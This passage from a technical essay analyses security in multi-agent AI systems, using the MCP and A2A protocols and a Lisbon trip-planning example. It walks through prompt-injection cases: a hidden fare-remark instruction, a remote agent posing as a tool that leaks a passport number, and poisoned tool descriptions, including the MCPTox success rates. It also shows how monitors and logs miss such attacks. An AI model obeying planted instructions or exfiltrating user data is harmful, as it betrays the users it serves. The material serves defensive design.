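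An agent's own memory raises a similar problem over time. Suppose A0 saves the line "U prefers to fly with airline Y" to a preferences file on one trip and reads it in a new session six months later.

Reddy and colleagues note that models are stateless, so the model in the later session has no access to the earlier one except through what A0's program supplies, and it receives the saved line as text from a file. This is true even though their definition of an agent includes internal state, so that one could say A0 is only remembering something and no second party exists.

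Suppose the line came from a remark that X attached to a fare. The file couldn't choose what to send, but the earlier run of A0 could, and X influenced that run. The line also gained authority along the way, since it began as a stranger's advertisement and now looks like U's own preference. An analyst who treats memory as part of the agent would find no outsider in the later session.

It is safer to count memory that lasts beyond one session as part of the environment, and to record who supplied each entry. One exception is a memory file that only the designers can write to, which is closer to configuration and can count as part of the agent. History within a session needs less attention because the analyst has already counted the exchange that brought the text in.

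### Clients and brokers

U types "a few days in Lisbon, not too expensive". The app turns this into "four nights, central hotel, total budget 800 euros" and sends it to A0.

The app could reasonably be treated as part of U, as part of A0, or as a separate party. Merging it with U keeps the analysis simple, since U chose to use the app and A0 receives one request from one source. If the same company built A0 and the app, the analyst could instead count the app as part of A0. Treating the app as a separate party takes more work, but only this option shows the difference between what U typed and what A0 received.

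If the app rewrites U's request with a fixed template, it has little choice over what it sends, and the analyst can read the template. If it uses a language model, it can choose what to write, and whatever it writes carries U's authority. Together, that choice and authority are the main reason to make the app a separate party. An instruction hidden in something U pasted into the app could shape the rewritten request, and A0 couldn't tell it from U's own wishes.

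The August draft includes a requirement that a request and its response should have a verifiable record attributing each change to the agent or intermediary that made it. This would help with changes of this kind further along. But the user–client link is out of scope, so the record need not include U's original words, and the designers would have to keep that text themselves.

If A0 sends its requests to A1 through a broker that only forwards them, the phrase "direct or brokered" in the draft's definition allows an analyst to count this as one exchange between A0 and A1. This keeps the analysis focused on the two agents that write the content, and it works if the agents encrypt their messages end to end and can detect missing ones.

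Without such protection, a broker that never alters messages can still read them, withhold them or deliver them to the wrong agent. If it withholds A1's warning that the last cheap flight is about to sell out, U pays more even though every message that arrived was accurate. "Choosing what to send" therefore has to include choosing whether to send a message and to whom.

Many intermediaries also do more than forward messages. Reddy and colleagues describe mediators that translate between protocols, choose recipients based on a request's content, check whether an action is allowed, and present credentials on the requesting agent's behalf. A mediator normally has to read a message to translate it or route it by content, so encrypting each link separately doesn't hide the content from the mediator. A mediator that presents credentials also holds some of the requesting agent's authority. An analyst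 should list mediators like these as parties with a link on each side. An intermediary that only forwards messages can share an entry with the network it runs on.

### A remote agent with a tool's permissions

Mistakes about the parties do the most damage when permissions depend on how each party is labelled. Suppose the designers replace A3 with another company's sightseeing agent and, because it is available over MCP, register it with A0 as a tool, like the calendar. A0's program asks U to confirm anything a remote agent proposes, but it lets A0 act on tool results without a check because A0's only tool until now was U's own calendar. A0 would therefore act on the new agent's proposals without asking U.

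The sightseeing agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction. It returns a list of museums and a note that the tickets require U's passport number. A0 finds the number in a calendar entry and calls the "tool" again with the number. The attacker's instruction then leads the sightseeing agent to forward the number.

The logs for A0 would show two authorised calls and two valid results. Checking message formats wouldn't help either. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) notes that a malicious MCP server can steer an agent while complying fully with the required format. It also suggests that a run of harmless results can build unearned trust in the server, since each result stays in the agent's context. For example, a few weeks of good museum tips could make the request for a passport number seem routine.

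Signs of the error usually appear before anything goes wrong. A supposed tool may ask for details that its description doesn't mention, suggest alternatives nobody requested, or give different answers to the same call when the underlying data hasn't changed. Each of these is a reason to ask the operator what is behind the interface, but none is proof, because an ordinary tool can do all of them after an update.

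Once the designers know, they have to change the permissions as well as the label, and adding a sentence such as "treat this tool with caution" to A0's prompt is a weak way to do it. Lee and Lee tested rules meant to protect certain data fields. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the rules were only in the prompt, and in none when a program enforced them at the tool call. However, the program exposed sensitive values outside the named fields in all seven tests that included them. A program that blocks a field called "passport number" could miss the same number in a free-text calendar entry.

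*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents in web browsers. The browser gives each tool a trust label based partly on its origin before the model sees the tool, and other software then uses the label to limit where data can go. The model doesn't have to judge whether a tool is trustworthy. In the Lisbon case, a label for the other company's origin would have separated the sightseeing agent from U's calendar even though both were registered as tools. But an origin label can't show whether a tool contains an agent, and a reputable company's agent can still pass on text from a hostile web page.

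Designers can also make the opposite mistake and give a parser or a currency converter all the restrictions meant for a remote agent. This is much less dangerous, but U would have to confirm results that could hardly have been different, and might then start to approve everything without reading it, including the request for a passport number.

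## Deciding what counts as a message

After listing the parties, an analyst has to decide which of the things that pass between them are messages. Many security requirements use the word. For example, a team may promise to sign and log every message, or to scan each one for planted instructions, but these promises cover only what the team counts as a message.

A message can be defined in at least three ways. The oldest definition comes from philosophy and treats a message as an act, such as asking or promising. Engineers more often mean whatever a protocol's specification calls a message. A broader definition counts any content that reaches a receiver and can change what the receiver does.

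The Lisbon system provides some items to test these on:

- U's request to A0 for a few days in Lisbon;
- A0's order to A1, "Find a flight on Friday";
- the list of flights that A1 sends back when it has finished;
- A1's Agent Card, which A0 read before it placed the order;
- the description of T1's search tool;
- T1's result, including the fare remark with the hidden instruction;
- an error text from T1, such as a complaint that the date is in the past;
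- a notice from T1 that its list of tools has changed.

### Messages as acts

A person who says "I promise to pay" is making a promise, not describing one. The philosopher J. L. Austin built speech-act theory on cases like this in the 1950s, and John Searle developed it further. Austin distinguished the words of an utterance, the act the speaker performs by uttering them, and the effect on the listener. If a hotel clerk says "The last room usually goes by six", the words describe a room, the act is probably a warning, and the effect may be that the listener books the room.

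Agent researchers turned this theory into message formats. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of the early 1990s, labels each message with a performative, such as ask or tell. Sander and colleagues say the set of performatives can be extended and is the basis for longer exchanges such as negotiation. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, later produced FIPA ACL, which Sander and colleagues call the first organised effort to standardise communication in the wider agent community.

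If A1 used FIPA ACL to tell A0 about a fare, the message might contain the following fields. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | inform | The act: A1 states that something is true |
| sender | A1 | Who performs the act |
| receiver | A0 | Whom A1 addresses |
| content | (price flight-17 120) | What A1 states |
| language | fipa-sl | The formal language of the content |
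| ontology | air-travel | The vocabulary that fixes what "price" means, and in which currency |
| protocol | fipa-request | The pattern of exchange to which the message belongs |
| conversation-id | lisbon-3 | The conversation to which it belongs |
| in-reply-to | fare-query-8 | The earlier message that it answers |

Only the performative is required. Replacing "inform" with "query-if" would turn the same content into a question about whether the flight costs 120 euros. A0's program can use the performative to distinguish the two messages without interpreting their content.

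The label is only useful if both sides agree on what it means, and FIPA defined it by the sender's state of mind. For a statement *p*, A1 may inform A0 only if this condition holds:

B(A1, *p*) ∧ ¬B(A1, Bif(A0, *p*) ∨ Uif(A0, *p*))

B(A1, *p*) means that A1 believes *p*. Bif(A0, *p*) means that A0 already believes either *p* or its opposite, and Uif(A0, *p*) means that A0 is unsure but leans one way. In words, A1 must believe that the flight costs 120 euros and must not think that A0 already has a view about it. A1 must also intend A0 to come to believe it.

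Michael Wooldridge objected in 1998 that nobody could check whether A1 follows the standard. An outsider would have to work out A1's beliefs from its program, and there was no general method for doing this with an arbitrary program. Munindar Singh made a related objection that year, that agents from different companies need rules that each can see the other keep or break, and they can't see each other's private beliefs. He proposed a definition based on public commitments instead. When A1 informs A0 that the price is 120 euros, it becomes committed to A0 that this is the price. If the airline then charges 150, anyone with the message and the receipt can see that A1 broke the commitment, whatever A1 believed.

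For a security analysis, Singh's argument seems stronger, because a hostile agent can claim to satisfy any condition that nobody can check. The mental definition is still useful for telling the designer of A1 when an inform is appropriate, and it is much easier to verify if one team has built all the agents and can read their code. Commitments also require someone to keep the records and someone with the power to enforce them.

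The objection largely holds for language models too. Researchers can train a probe on a model's internal activations to estimate whether it represents a statement as true, but this requires access to the model, and the results are open to dispute. A0's operator normally has no such access to A1. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a principle that agents cooperate without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". A belief condition therefore couldn't be checked over A2A even if probes were reliable. It might also be the wrong condition, because a model can invent a fare without intending to deceive, and U still overpays.

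Commitments apply better to AI agents, but they have to belong to the organisation behind the agent. The message format doesn't determine when a model's sentence binds that organisation. The content also has to be checkable, as in "the flight costs 120 euros" but not "the hotel is in a charming area".

KQML and FIPA ACL never spread much beyond research and specialised systems. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, attribute this largely to their dependence on handcrafted ontologies like the air-travel vocabulary in the table. These took a lot of work to maintain and didn't work well with ordinary web interfaces. Language models can read plain sentences, so MCP and A2A work without a shared ontology or performatives. The role field in an A2A message shows which side sent it, but not whether the sender is asking, stating or promising something.

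Among the test items, this account fits U's request and A0's order well, since both are requests, and also A1's list of flights, which informs. The Agent Card is a kind of promise. Ghumare calls its list of capabilities "a promise, not a wish list", because an agent whose card doesn't offer push notifications must refuse them with a specific error. T1's result is harder to classify, since an ordinary search program has no beliefs to express, but on Singh's view we can still treat T1's operator as committed to the fares. The tool's description often mixes acts by stating what the tool does and telling the model when to use it.

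This account helps explain the fare remark. T1's result as a whole informs A1 of some fares, but one sentence in it has the form of a request, and the attack succeeds if A1 carries it out. A program built for FIPA ACL would normally store the content of an inform as a claim and act only on messages labeled "request". Nothing enforces that difference in A1's context window. A designer could add performatives to the Lisbon system, but if a language model assigned them by reading the text, whoever wrote the text could influence the label.

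### Messages as the specification defines them

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines messages much more precisely. MCP has three types, all in JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions on another computer. A request has an identifier, a method name and usually some parameters. A response repeats the identifier and contains a result or an error. A notification has no identifier, and the receiver must not reply to it. When A1 searches for flights, its client sends a request with the method "tools/call" and T1 returns a response.

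The three types have stayed the same, but the rules about who may send them have changed. In Model Context Protocol (2025), the June version, either side could send a request. In the July 2026 version, only the client can. Suppose T1 needs to know whether U would accept a night flight. Under the older rules, T1 sent the client a request for input and the client sent a response. T1 now puts the question in an "input required" result. U sees the same question either way. But a team whose rule was "inspect every request that a server sends" would have inspected the question in 2025 and would miss it now, because servers no longer send requests.

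MCP messages also don't reliably identify their senders. Clients and servers can report their own name and version number, but the protocol doesn't verify this information. Model Context Protocol therefore advises against relying on it for security decisions. A log entry that names T1 as the sender shows only that the software on the other end used T1's name.

A2A uses "message" more narrowly, for one turn between a client and a remote agent, made up of parts such as text or a file. Tasks and artifacts are separate objects. The operations in *Package a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's developer reference, reflect this difference. A client can send or stream a message but can't fetch that message on its own afterwards, though it can fetch a task. An Agent Card is a static resource that a client can only read.

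A0's order to A1 is therefore a message, and A1's finished list of flights is normally an artifact. Whether the list is an artifact depends partly on how A1's developers built it, because an agent may answer a simple request with a message and skip the task. A2A Protocol's *life of a task* also describes hybrid agents, which use messages to negotiate the scope of the work and switch to a task once they agree. So an identical list of flights could arrive as a message from one agent and as an artifact from another.

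This matters for logging. Each item in an A2A stream contains exactly one of four things: a message, a task, a status update or an artifact update. A log that kept only the messages would contain A1's answers to trivial questions but omit the results of all its real work. Records retrieved later can also be incomplete. According to Google Cloud's *Task*, a task's history holds its turns and its artifacts hold its results. A client that asks an A2A server for a list of tasks gets no artifacts unless it requests them, so an auditor who relied on the default settings might conclude that A1 never sent any flights. The client can also request the messages in a task's history, but the server may return fewer than it asked for.

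The word "message" also means different things at different layers. If A0 and A1 run A2A over JSON-RPC, one of its options, the artifact with the flights travels inside a JSON-RPC response. In MCP's terms, that response is a message. A2A's data model is written in Protocol Buffers, where every data structure is called a "message", even the Agent Card. So two engineers can both read the specification correctly and still disagree about whether A1's list is a message.

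In an August 2026 Internet-Draft, Reddy and colleagues try to define a message without depending on one protocol. They call it "a discrete unit of communication exchanged between agents" that contains structured data, such as a task request, a response or a progress update. Read literally, this definition excludes everything that users and tools send. Of the eight test items, only A0's order and A1's list clearly qualify.

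The rest of the draft doesn't follow the literal reading. Its common requirements apply to exchanges with tools as well as with other agents. For a single agent that uses tools to carry out a user's task, the draft also asks for error message types on both interfaces, including one for failed tool calls. It requires a cancellation message that a client can send in this case too, although the client may be an ordinary application. Reddy and colleagues most likely wrote the definition with delegation between agents in mind and didn't mean to restrict the requirements.

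A security policy that copies the draft's definition of "message" could still leave some traffic unprotected. The draft requires encryption and tamper protection for "all protocol traffic", which covers T1's results. If a team paraphrased this as "all messages" and kept the draft's definition, its policy would no longer require either protection on the links to T0, T1, T2 and T3. The simplest fix is to replace "between agents" in the definition with "between an agent and any other party".

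Despite these problems, the specification is the right authority for some purposes. A program can check whether a response has the correct identifier and a permitted type, and two teams that use the same version of MCP will count the same requests. Neither of the other accounts is as precise. But a specification defines which objects the software has to accept, and an attacker can write a response that follows all of its rules.

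### Messages as anything that can change what the receiver does

The broadest definition counts content as a message if it reaches a receiver and can change the receiver's behaviour, regardless of what the sender meant or what a specification calls it. This is close to the last of Austin's three aspects, the effect on the listener.

It is safer to define a message as content that can change what the receiver does than as content that did change it. A1 might ignore the fare remark today but obey it after its developers switch to a new model. If only actual effects counted, the remark would become a message only after the switch, and an analyst could identify messages only after an attack had worked. One practical test is to imagine that the worst possible author had written the content and ask whether the receiver could then act differently.

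Tool descriptions pass this test easily. In MCP, the client receives each description as one field in a response to the method "tools/list", and a single response may contain dozens of descriptions. The client then typically puts them in the model's context window so that the model can choose a tool. They are meant to influence the model. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises developers whose tools keep a shopping cart to state in the description how long the cart lasts, so that the model can consider this when deciding whether to create one.

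The specification's count differs from the count by effect here because clients can store the list. In an example from the same document, the server allows the client to reuse a list for five minutes. A1 might run its model 30 times in that period with the description of T1 in every prompt. A log of MCP messages would show one response containing the description, possibly from before U made any request, but the count by effect would be 30 because the description reaches the model in each run.

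*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm a tool's description can do. The benchmark used three attack patterns to generate about 1,300 test cases, in ten categories of risk, from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, a tool's description contained a planted instruction to misuse other, legitimate tools. The attack could work without the model calling the poisoned tool, because reading the description was enough. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested 20 language models on these cases.

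The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases against o1-mini, the highest rate in the study. Models rarely refused outright, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks therefore failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the planted instruction. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute to those models following instructions better.

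The study shows that a description can change an agent's behaviour without any call to the tool it describes. A monitor that inspected only tool calls and their results would have seen the misuse of the legitimate tools but not the text that caused it. The models in the benchmark are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The servers were real but the attacks were synthetic, so the results don't show how common poisoned descriptions are in practice.

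An Agent Card does a similar job between agents. Ghumare explains that a routing agent reads the skills on a card to decide where to send work, and he compares the card's examples to product copy. A dishonest company could describe its agent as the best choice for every kind of travel and attract work that should have gone elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues require that advertised capabilities be protected against tampering. This would show A0 that nobody had altered A1's card since A1's operator published it, but it would not detect the operator's own exaggerations.

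Error texts are easy to overlook as messages. MCP distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. Clients may show the model protocol errors and should show it execution errors, because the model can often use the latter to correct its call. This advice is sensible, but it also gives a hostile server a recommended way to put text in front of the model when the model is using that text to choose its next action.

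Execution errors are also easy to miss in a log. In MCP they arrive as ordinary results with a flag that marks them as errors, so a search for error responses won't find them. A1's own software may also produce text that looks like a server's error if it times out waiting for T1. Model Context Protocol advises developers to make the two distinguishable.

T1's ordinary results raise the question of how large a message is. A result may contain structured content, which the client can check against a schema (a formal description of the permitted fields), along with a text version of the same data. Model Context Protocol recommends that servers supply both. The schema check covers only the structured content, so if the client gives the model the text version, the model could receive the fare remark even after a successful check. The remark could also pass the check as part of the structured content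 if the schema has a remarks field that accepts any string.

A specification would count T1's result as one response, but dividing it by author would be more useful for security. The fares and the layout come from T1's operator, and the remark comes from whoever supplied it to X. A single label such as "from T1, trusted" would therefore be wrong about the remark, even though it fits the fares and the layout. Parts in A2A don't solve this. A part is the smallest unit of content, but a sender can still mix several authors' words in one part.

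MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output. That helps with text that could run as code on a web page, but there is no reliable way to sanitise an English sentence that a model might take as an instruction. T1 could remove all remarks, including useful ones, or pass them on in a separate field with their source, which would at least let A1's program treat them differently.

One drawback of counting messages by effect is that the analyst can no longer work from the specification alone. For example, a protocol error is a message to A1's model only if A1's client forwards it, and the analyst has to read the client's code or run a test to find out. The answer may change when the client is updated. Another drawback is that the definition is very broad. Almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's output slightly, so a team that took "can change what the receiver does" literally would have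 to count even punctuation as a message.

A reasonable rule is to count content as a message only if someone other than the receiving agent's designers could have written it and it could change the agent's actions, not just its wording. This excludes the fixed text that A1's program puts around every tool result. It includes the tool descriptions, the card, the remark, the error text and A1's note in the shared file S, although no specification in the system counts that note as a message.

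The notice that T1's tools have changed is the only test item that is less important in this account than in the specification. It is a full MCP notification, but it contains little more than its method name and has no text for the model to read. It can still make A1's client fetch the tool list again, and the new descriptions in that list could change A1's plans.

### Messages without words

All the items so far contain text a person could read. Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which one model passes its internal computations directly to another.

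A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. The intermediate results are called hidden states. For every token, each layer also computes two more lists, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Programs normally store these in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

When A1 writes a sentence to A2, A1's model reduces its hidden states to words, and A2's model computes its own keys and values from those words. Alternatively, A1's cache of keys and values can be copied into A2's. A2's model then continues as though it had already processed everything A1's model had, even though A2 received no text.

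The agents in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reasoned without words. At each step, an agent's model fed its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. When one agent finished, the program passed its cache to the next, layer by layer, and only the last agent wrote out an answer. The method needed no additional training, but the agents' models had to have the same internal structure.

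They compared this system with single models and with groups of agents that exchanged text, on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. The system was up to 14.6% more accurate, produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. The accuracy figure is a maximum, and the benchmarks have definite right answers, so the gain on a task like planning a trip could be quite different. The savings in tokens and time are easier to believe, since the agents skipped the slow step of writing.

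Those missing tokens are also what an auditor would have read. In a text-based system, the words that A1 sends A2 are a complete record of what A2 received from A1, even if they don't show why A1 chose them. With a copied cache, that record is an array of numbers, so a filter can't search it for a passport number or an instruction, and U can't read it to find out why A2 picked a particular hotel. If the fare remark had influenced A1's hidden states, that influence could pass to A2 without the remark appearing on the link between them.

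The auditor can still use the program to record which agent sent a cache to which, when, and how large it was. The program can also save the array and run A2 again from the same starting point, as long as the operator keeps the exact version of the model. It could also ask a model to continue from the cache and describe its contents, but that description is new text generated by a model and may leave out what the auditor is looking for.

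None of this is urgent for agents from different companies, because copying a cache requires access to the inside of both models, which commercial model services don't generally give their customers. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) removed one obstacle by training a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that a different model can use, but somebody still has to control both models. The more likely case is a single operator that runs A0 to A3 on its own machines and switches to hidden states because they are faster, a change that its diagram of the system would not show.

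The act account is of little use here, because no one can identify a statement or request in an array of numbers. The specifications don't help much either. Neither MCP nor A2A defines a type for a cache, but an A2A part can contain raw bytes, so A1 could send its cache inside a valid message. Only the account based on effect identifies the exchange as a message because of what it does.

### The items compared

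The table adds A1's note in S and a copied cache to the eight original items.

| Item | As an act | Under the current specifications | By its possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| U's request to A0 | Yes, a request | Outside MCP and A2A; depends on the front-end protocol | Yes |
| A0's order to A1 | Yes, a request | Yes, an A2A message | Yes |
| A1's finished list of flights | Yes, an inform | Usually an A2A artifact; a message if A1 opens no task | Yes |
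| A1's Agent Card | Yes, a kind of promise | No, an A2A metadata document | Yes, before A0 has sent A1 anything |
| Description of T1's search tool | Partly; it mixes statements and instructions | One field in an MCP response | Yes, each time it is in the prompt |
| T1's result with the fare remark | An inform, if T1's operator is the speaker; the remark works as a request | Yes, one MCP response | Yes, with the remark counted separately |
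| Error text from T1 about the date | An inform, on the same condition | Yes, an MCP response with an error flag | Yes, if the client shows it to the model |
| Notice that T1's tools have changed | An inform, on the same condition | Yes, an MCP notification | Only through the new list that the client fetches |
| A1's note in S | Doubtful, since it has no addressee | No | Yes |
| A1's cache, copied to A2 | No act that anyone can identify | No type for it, though A2A can carry the bytes | Yes |

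For a security analysis, the last column should decide what goes on the list, but the other two are worth recording for each entry. The specification's type shows an engineer where to find the item in a log. The act shows what the item was supposed to do, which makes it easier to notice a request inside an item that should only inform. Requirements are easier to apply if they avoid the word "message". "Log every message" leaves A1's developers to choose among the columns. If the requirement is instead "log all outside content that enters A1's model, with its source", it covers the tool description and the error text, and the developers would have to say how they intend to handle a cache.

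## Deciding what counts as a protocol

Security policies often refer to protocols as well as messages. A company might let its agents deal with outsiders only over an approved protocol, and a firewall can enforce much of that rule. The protection this gives depends on what the company accepts as a protocol. Some definitions require little more than a shared message format, while others also require rules about who may send what at each point and what the parties then owe each other.

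### Format, order and meaning

Definitions of a protocol usually start from computer networking. Sander and colleagues describe a protocol as a formal set of rules or conventions that specifies the format, sequence and meaning of messages. They also quote Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who designed the internet's core protocols and described a protocol more briefly as "a set of agreed-upon conventions".

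HTTP, the protocol of the web, defines the layout of a browser's request, requires the server to respond only after a request, and gives status codes a meaning, such as 404 when the server couldn't find the page. HTTP doesn't specify what the words on a web page mean. That was rarely a problem while people read the pages, but an agent may act on those words without anyone looking at them.

MCP and A2A are strongest on format. Version 1.0 of A2A defines its data types in Protocol Buffers, with one standard way to write them as JSON. Ghumare warns that the change breaks older software. Earlier versions identified each object by a "kind" field, and a running task had the state "working". Version 1.0 removes the field and renames the state "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A list of approved protocols therefore needs version numbers, because two agents can both use A2A and still fail to read each other's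 messages, and a monitor that checks for the old state names will miss every task that a 1.0 agent reports.

Both protocols fix less of the message order. MCP pairs each response with a request, but A1 can call T1's tools in any order unless T1's own code prevents it. A2A adds a life cycle for tasks, so an agent can pause a task to ask for input, and nobody can restart a task that has finished or failed. Neither protocol requires A2 to receive a price before it books a room.

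The two protocols specify less about meaning than about anything else. Each defines its own vocabulary, such as what an error code or a task state means, but treats a phrase like "a central hotel, not too expensive" as uninterpreted text.

### Layers for meaning

*Beyond Message Passing*, the survey by Yuan and colleagues, is largely about this gap. It divides agent communication into three layers, modelled on human conversation. The communication layer carries bytes between the two sides. The syntactic layer gives the bytes a structure both sides can parse. The semantic layer concerns whether both sides understand the request the same way.

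Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant Springfield in Illinois or Massachusetts. Current protocols would deliver and parse the request correctly, but the researchers argue that these protocols have no built-in way to resolve the ambiguity.

In a comparison of 18 protocols, most had increasingly mature support for transport, streaming, message schemas and task life cycles, but limited support for clarifying a request, aligning context or verifying an outcome. Developers therefore handle these last three tasks in prompts, wrappers and application code, which makes systems harder to maintain and to connect with one another.

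This finding may be slightly unfair to the protocols on clarification. A1 could use A2A's pause for input to ask "Which Springfield?", and an MCP server can ask with an "input required" result. But the finding mostly stands, because neither protocol has a rule about when an agent must ask. If A1's model gives Illinois high confidence, A1 will not pause, and A0 may not detect the error until U has a ticket to the wrong city.

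It also matters for security, because a line about ambiguous cities in A1's prompt is a weaker safeguard than a program that rejects any booking without an airport code.

The layer name "communication" can mislead. In this scheme it covers only transmission, and Yuan and colleagues also place communication security there (confidentiality, protection against tampering, and protection against an attacker who resends an old message). Saying that "the communication layer is secure" would then mean only that nobody had read, changed or replayed the bytes. The scheme by Kong and colleagues calls roughly the same level "data transmission", which is harder to misunderstand.

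*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes adding two layers to the network. Engineers conventionally number the existing layers from one, the physical signal, to seven, the application. The eighth would standardise the structure of agents' messages, including performatives such as "request" and "inform" and patterns such as request and reply. In the ninth, agents would agree on a shared context before starting work, in the form of a schema that defines the task's concepts and parameters.

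The ninth layer addresses the Springfield problem because the agreed schema could require an airport code where A0 would otherwise have written a city. However, someone has to write the schemas, which was also a problem with FIPA ACL. Language models can draft a schema far more easily than a committee can, so this objection is weaker than it was. But two agents can still agree on a field called "total price" and differ about whether it includes the city tax.

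### Rules about who may send what, and when

Researchers on multi-agent systems have often used "protocol" in a stricter sense, to mean rules that constrain the conversation itself. A well-formed message can still break these rules if the wrong party sends it or the right party sends it at the wrong time.

The best-known example is the contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980 as a way for one program to find another to do a job. FIPA later standardised a version with its own performatives. Suppose A2 stops using its search tool and deals directly with the agents of three hotels, H1, H2 and H3:

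| Message | Content | When the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 to all three: call for proposals | Four nights in Lisbon, answers by 18:00 | At the start |
| H1 to A2: propose | 480 euros | After the call, before the deadline |
| H2 to A2: refuse | No rooms left | After the call, before the deadline |
| H3 to A2: propose | 520 euros | After the call, before the deadline |
| A2 to H1: accept | The offer of 480 euros | After H1's proposal |
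| A2 to H3: reject | The offer of 520 euros | After H3's proposal |
| H1 to A2: inform, or failure | A booking number, or the reason there is none | After A2's acceptance |

Because A2 never accepted H3's offer, a program could reject a booking number sent by H3 without understanding the content. In plain A2A, however, a confirmation from H3 could be a valid result.

The order of messages does not show what anyone owes. If H1 accepts the booking and then charges 600 euros, every message may still have arrived in its proper turn. Singh's public commitments deal with this, and in the early 2000s he and Pınar Yolum developed protocols based on them. They write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. H1's proposal creates

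C(H1, A2, A2 pays 480, H1 reserves the room)

and A2's acceptance creates the matching commitment in the other direction. The obligations then change as the parties act:

| Event | What H1 owes A2 | What A2 owes H1 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 proposes 480 euros | The room, if A2 pays | Nothing |
| A2 accepts | The room, if A2 pays | 480 euros, if H1 reserves the room |
| H1 reserves the room | Nothing more | 480 euros |
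| A2 pays | Nothing | Nothing |

A2 could also pay before H1 reserves anything. H1 would then owe the room unconditionally, and A2 would owe nothing. Both orders are acceptable because every commitment is met in the end. The protocol therefore restricts the order of steps less than the contract net does, but it restricts outcomes more. A charge of 600 euros now conflicts with a recorded commitment.

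A program can detect a broken commitment only if it can observe both the reservation and the payment. Singh's later Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (2011) offers rules that are easier to check. For each message, the designer lists the information the sender must already have and the information the message creates, rather than specifying the order of messages. Nobody may create the same item of information twice in one transaction.

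| Message | Needs | Creates |
|---|---|---|
| A2 to H1: ask | | Transaction number, dates |
| H1 to A2: quote | Transaction number, dates | Price |
| A2 to H1: accept | Transaction number, dates, price | Decision |
| A2 to H1: decline | Transaction number, dates, price | Decision |

The order of the messages follows from the information they need and create. A2 can't accept before H1 has quoted, because only the quote creates a price. A2 also can't both accept and decline, because each message would create the decision. If a planted instruction led A2 to accept at 900 euros when the quote was 480, a small program on A2's side could stop the message before it left.

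Some of this is coming back for agents that spend money. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a guest's agent bargains with a hotel's. The buyer sets a mandate and the seller submits a sealed bid. An arbiter made of ordinary code then decides whether a deal is possible, so neither side has to reveal its limit to the other. The consumer must separately approve the deal before any payment is made. The language models still find the hotel and handle the conversation, but they can't change the rules of the sale.

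Critics usually object that strict protocols are rigid and take a lot of work to implement. Yuan and colleagues list the contract net among several earlier frameworks that had adoption problems, for much the same reasons as FIPA ACL. The table above also has no message that would let H1 offer a smaller room with breakfast included, and such flexible bargaining is one of the main attractions of language models.

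But A2 doesn't need a contract net for ordinary conversation, such as discussing breakfast. Strict rules could apply only to the few messages that commit money or release personal data. They could also run on top of A2A, with the proposal and the acceptance as structured content in A2A messages. A system could therefore use MCP or A2A to carry messages and take its rules for particular kinds of exchange from the older tradition.

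### Protocols that agents agree on at run time

Agora, a protocol for agents built on language models, instead leaves much of the agreement to the agents.

Sander and colleagues trace the reasoning behind Agora to a trilemma. Agora's designers argue that no protocol can maximize versatility, efficiency and portability together. A versatile protocol supports many kinds of message, from plain text to structured data. An efficient one uses little computing power and network capacity, and a portable one is easy for any agent to adopt. For example, a dedicated format for fare queries would take little computing power but couldn't be used to discuss baggage rules. Plain English can handle both, but a language model has to read every message.

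In Agora, agents describe a protocol in a plain-text document. According to IBM's *AI 에이전트 프로토콜이란 무엇인가요?*, a Korean guide to agent protocols, the document begins with a name, a description and a note on whether it covers one round of conversation or several. The instructions that follow mix natural language and code. The agents negotiate which document to use, and each document has an identifier based on a hash, a short string computed from its text. The agents then communicate over HTTPS in JSON.

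For instance, A1 and an airline's agent might agree on a document under which A1 sends the departure airport, destination and date, and the airline's agent returns a list of flights with prices in euros including tax. Agora fixes how the two agents refer to the document, which in turn fixes the format, order and meaning of the messages in fare queries. The document would count as a protocol in the networking sense even if nobody else used it, and it could be as strict as a contract net.

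A protocol document is a security risk because a stranger may have written it. A1's model has to read the document to follow it, so a hostile agent could propose one that also asks for the passenger's passport number "for validation". A matching hash shows only that both sides have the same text, not that the text is harmless or that two different models will understand it in the same way. An analyst also can't review such a protocol before deployment, because it may not exist yet.

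Agents could propose documents freely but use them for anything sensitive only after a person has approved the document's exact hash. This would be slow for new partners, and even correcting a typo would void the approval. Still, it would keep most of the benefit while replacing an open-ended negotiation with a list that somebody can inspect.

### What surveys accept as protocols

Surveys disagree about which protocols to include because their definitions differ so widely. Ehtesham and colleagues compared four protocols, Sander and colleagues nine, Yang and colleagues 14 and Yuan and colleagues 18. Sander and colleagues published last but compared the second-fewest, so the differences reflect how the researchers selected protocols at least as much as how many existed at the time.

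The selection by Sander and colleagues is the easiest to examine because they followed a standard method for building taxonomies. They first set the taxonomy's purpose, an overarching characteristic from which the others had to follow, and the conditions for stopping. They then worked in five rounds, three that started from protocols and looked for shared features, and two that started from a concept and tested it against the protocols. The nine protocols they selected were all open source, actively maintained and demonstrably in use.

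The result has five dimensions:

- counterparty: whether the other side is an agent or "context", such as a tool or a data source;
- payload: what form the content takes;
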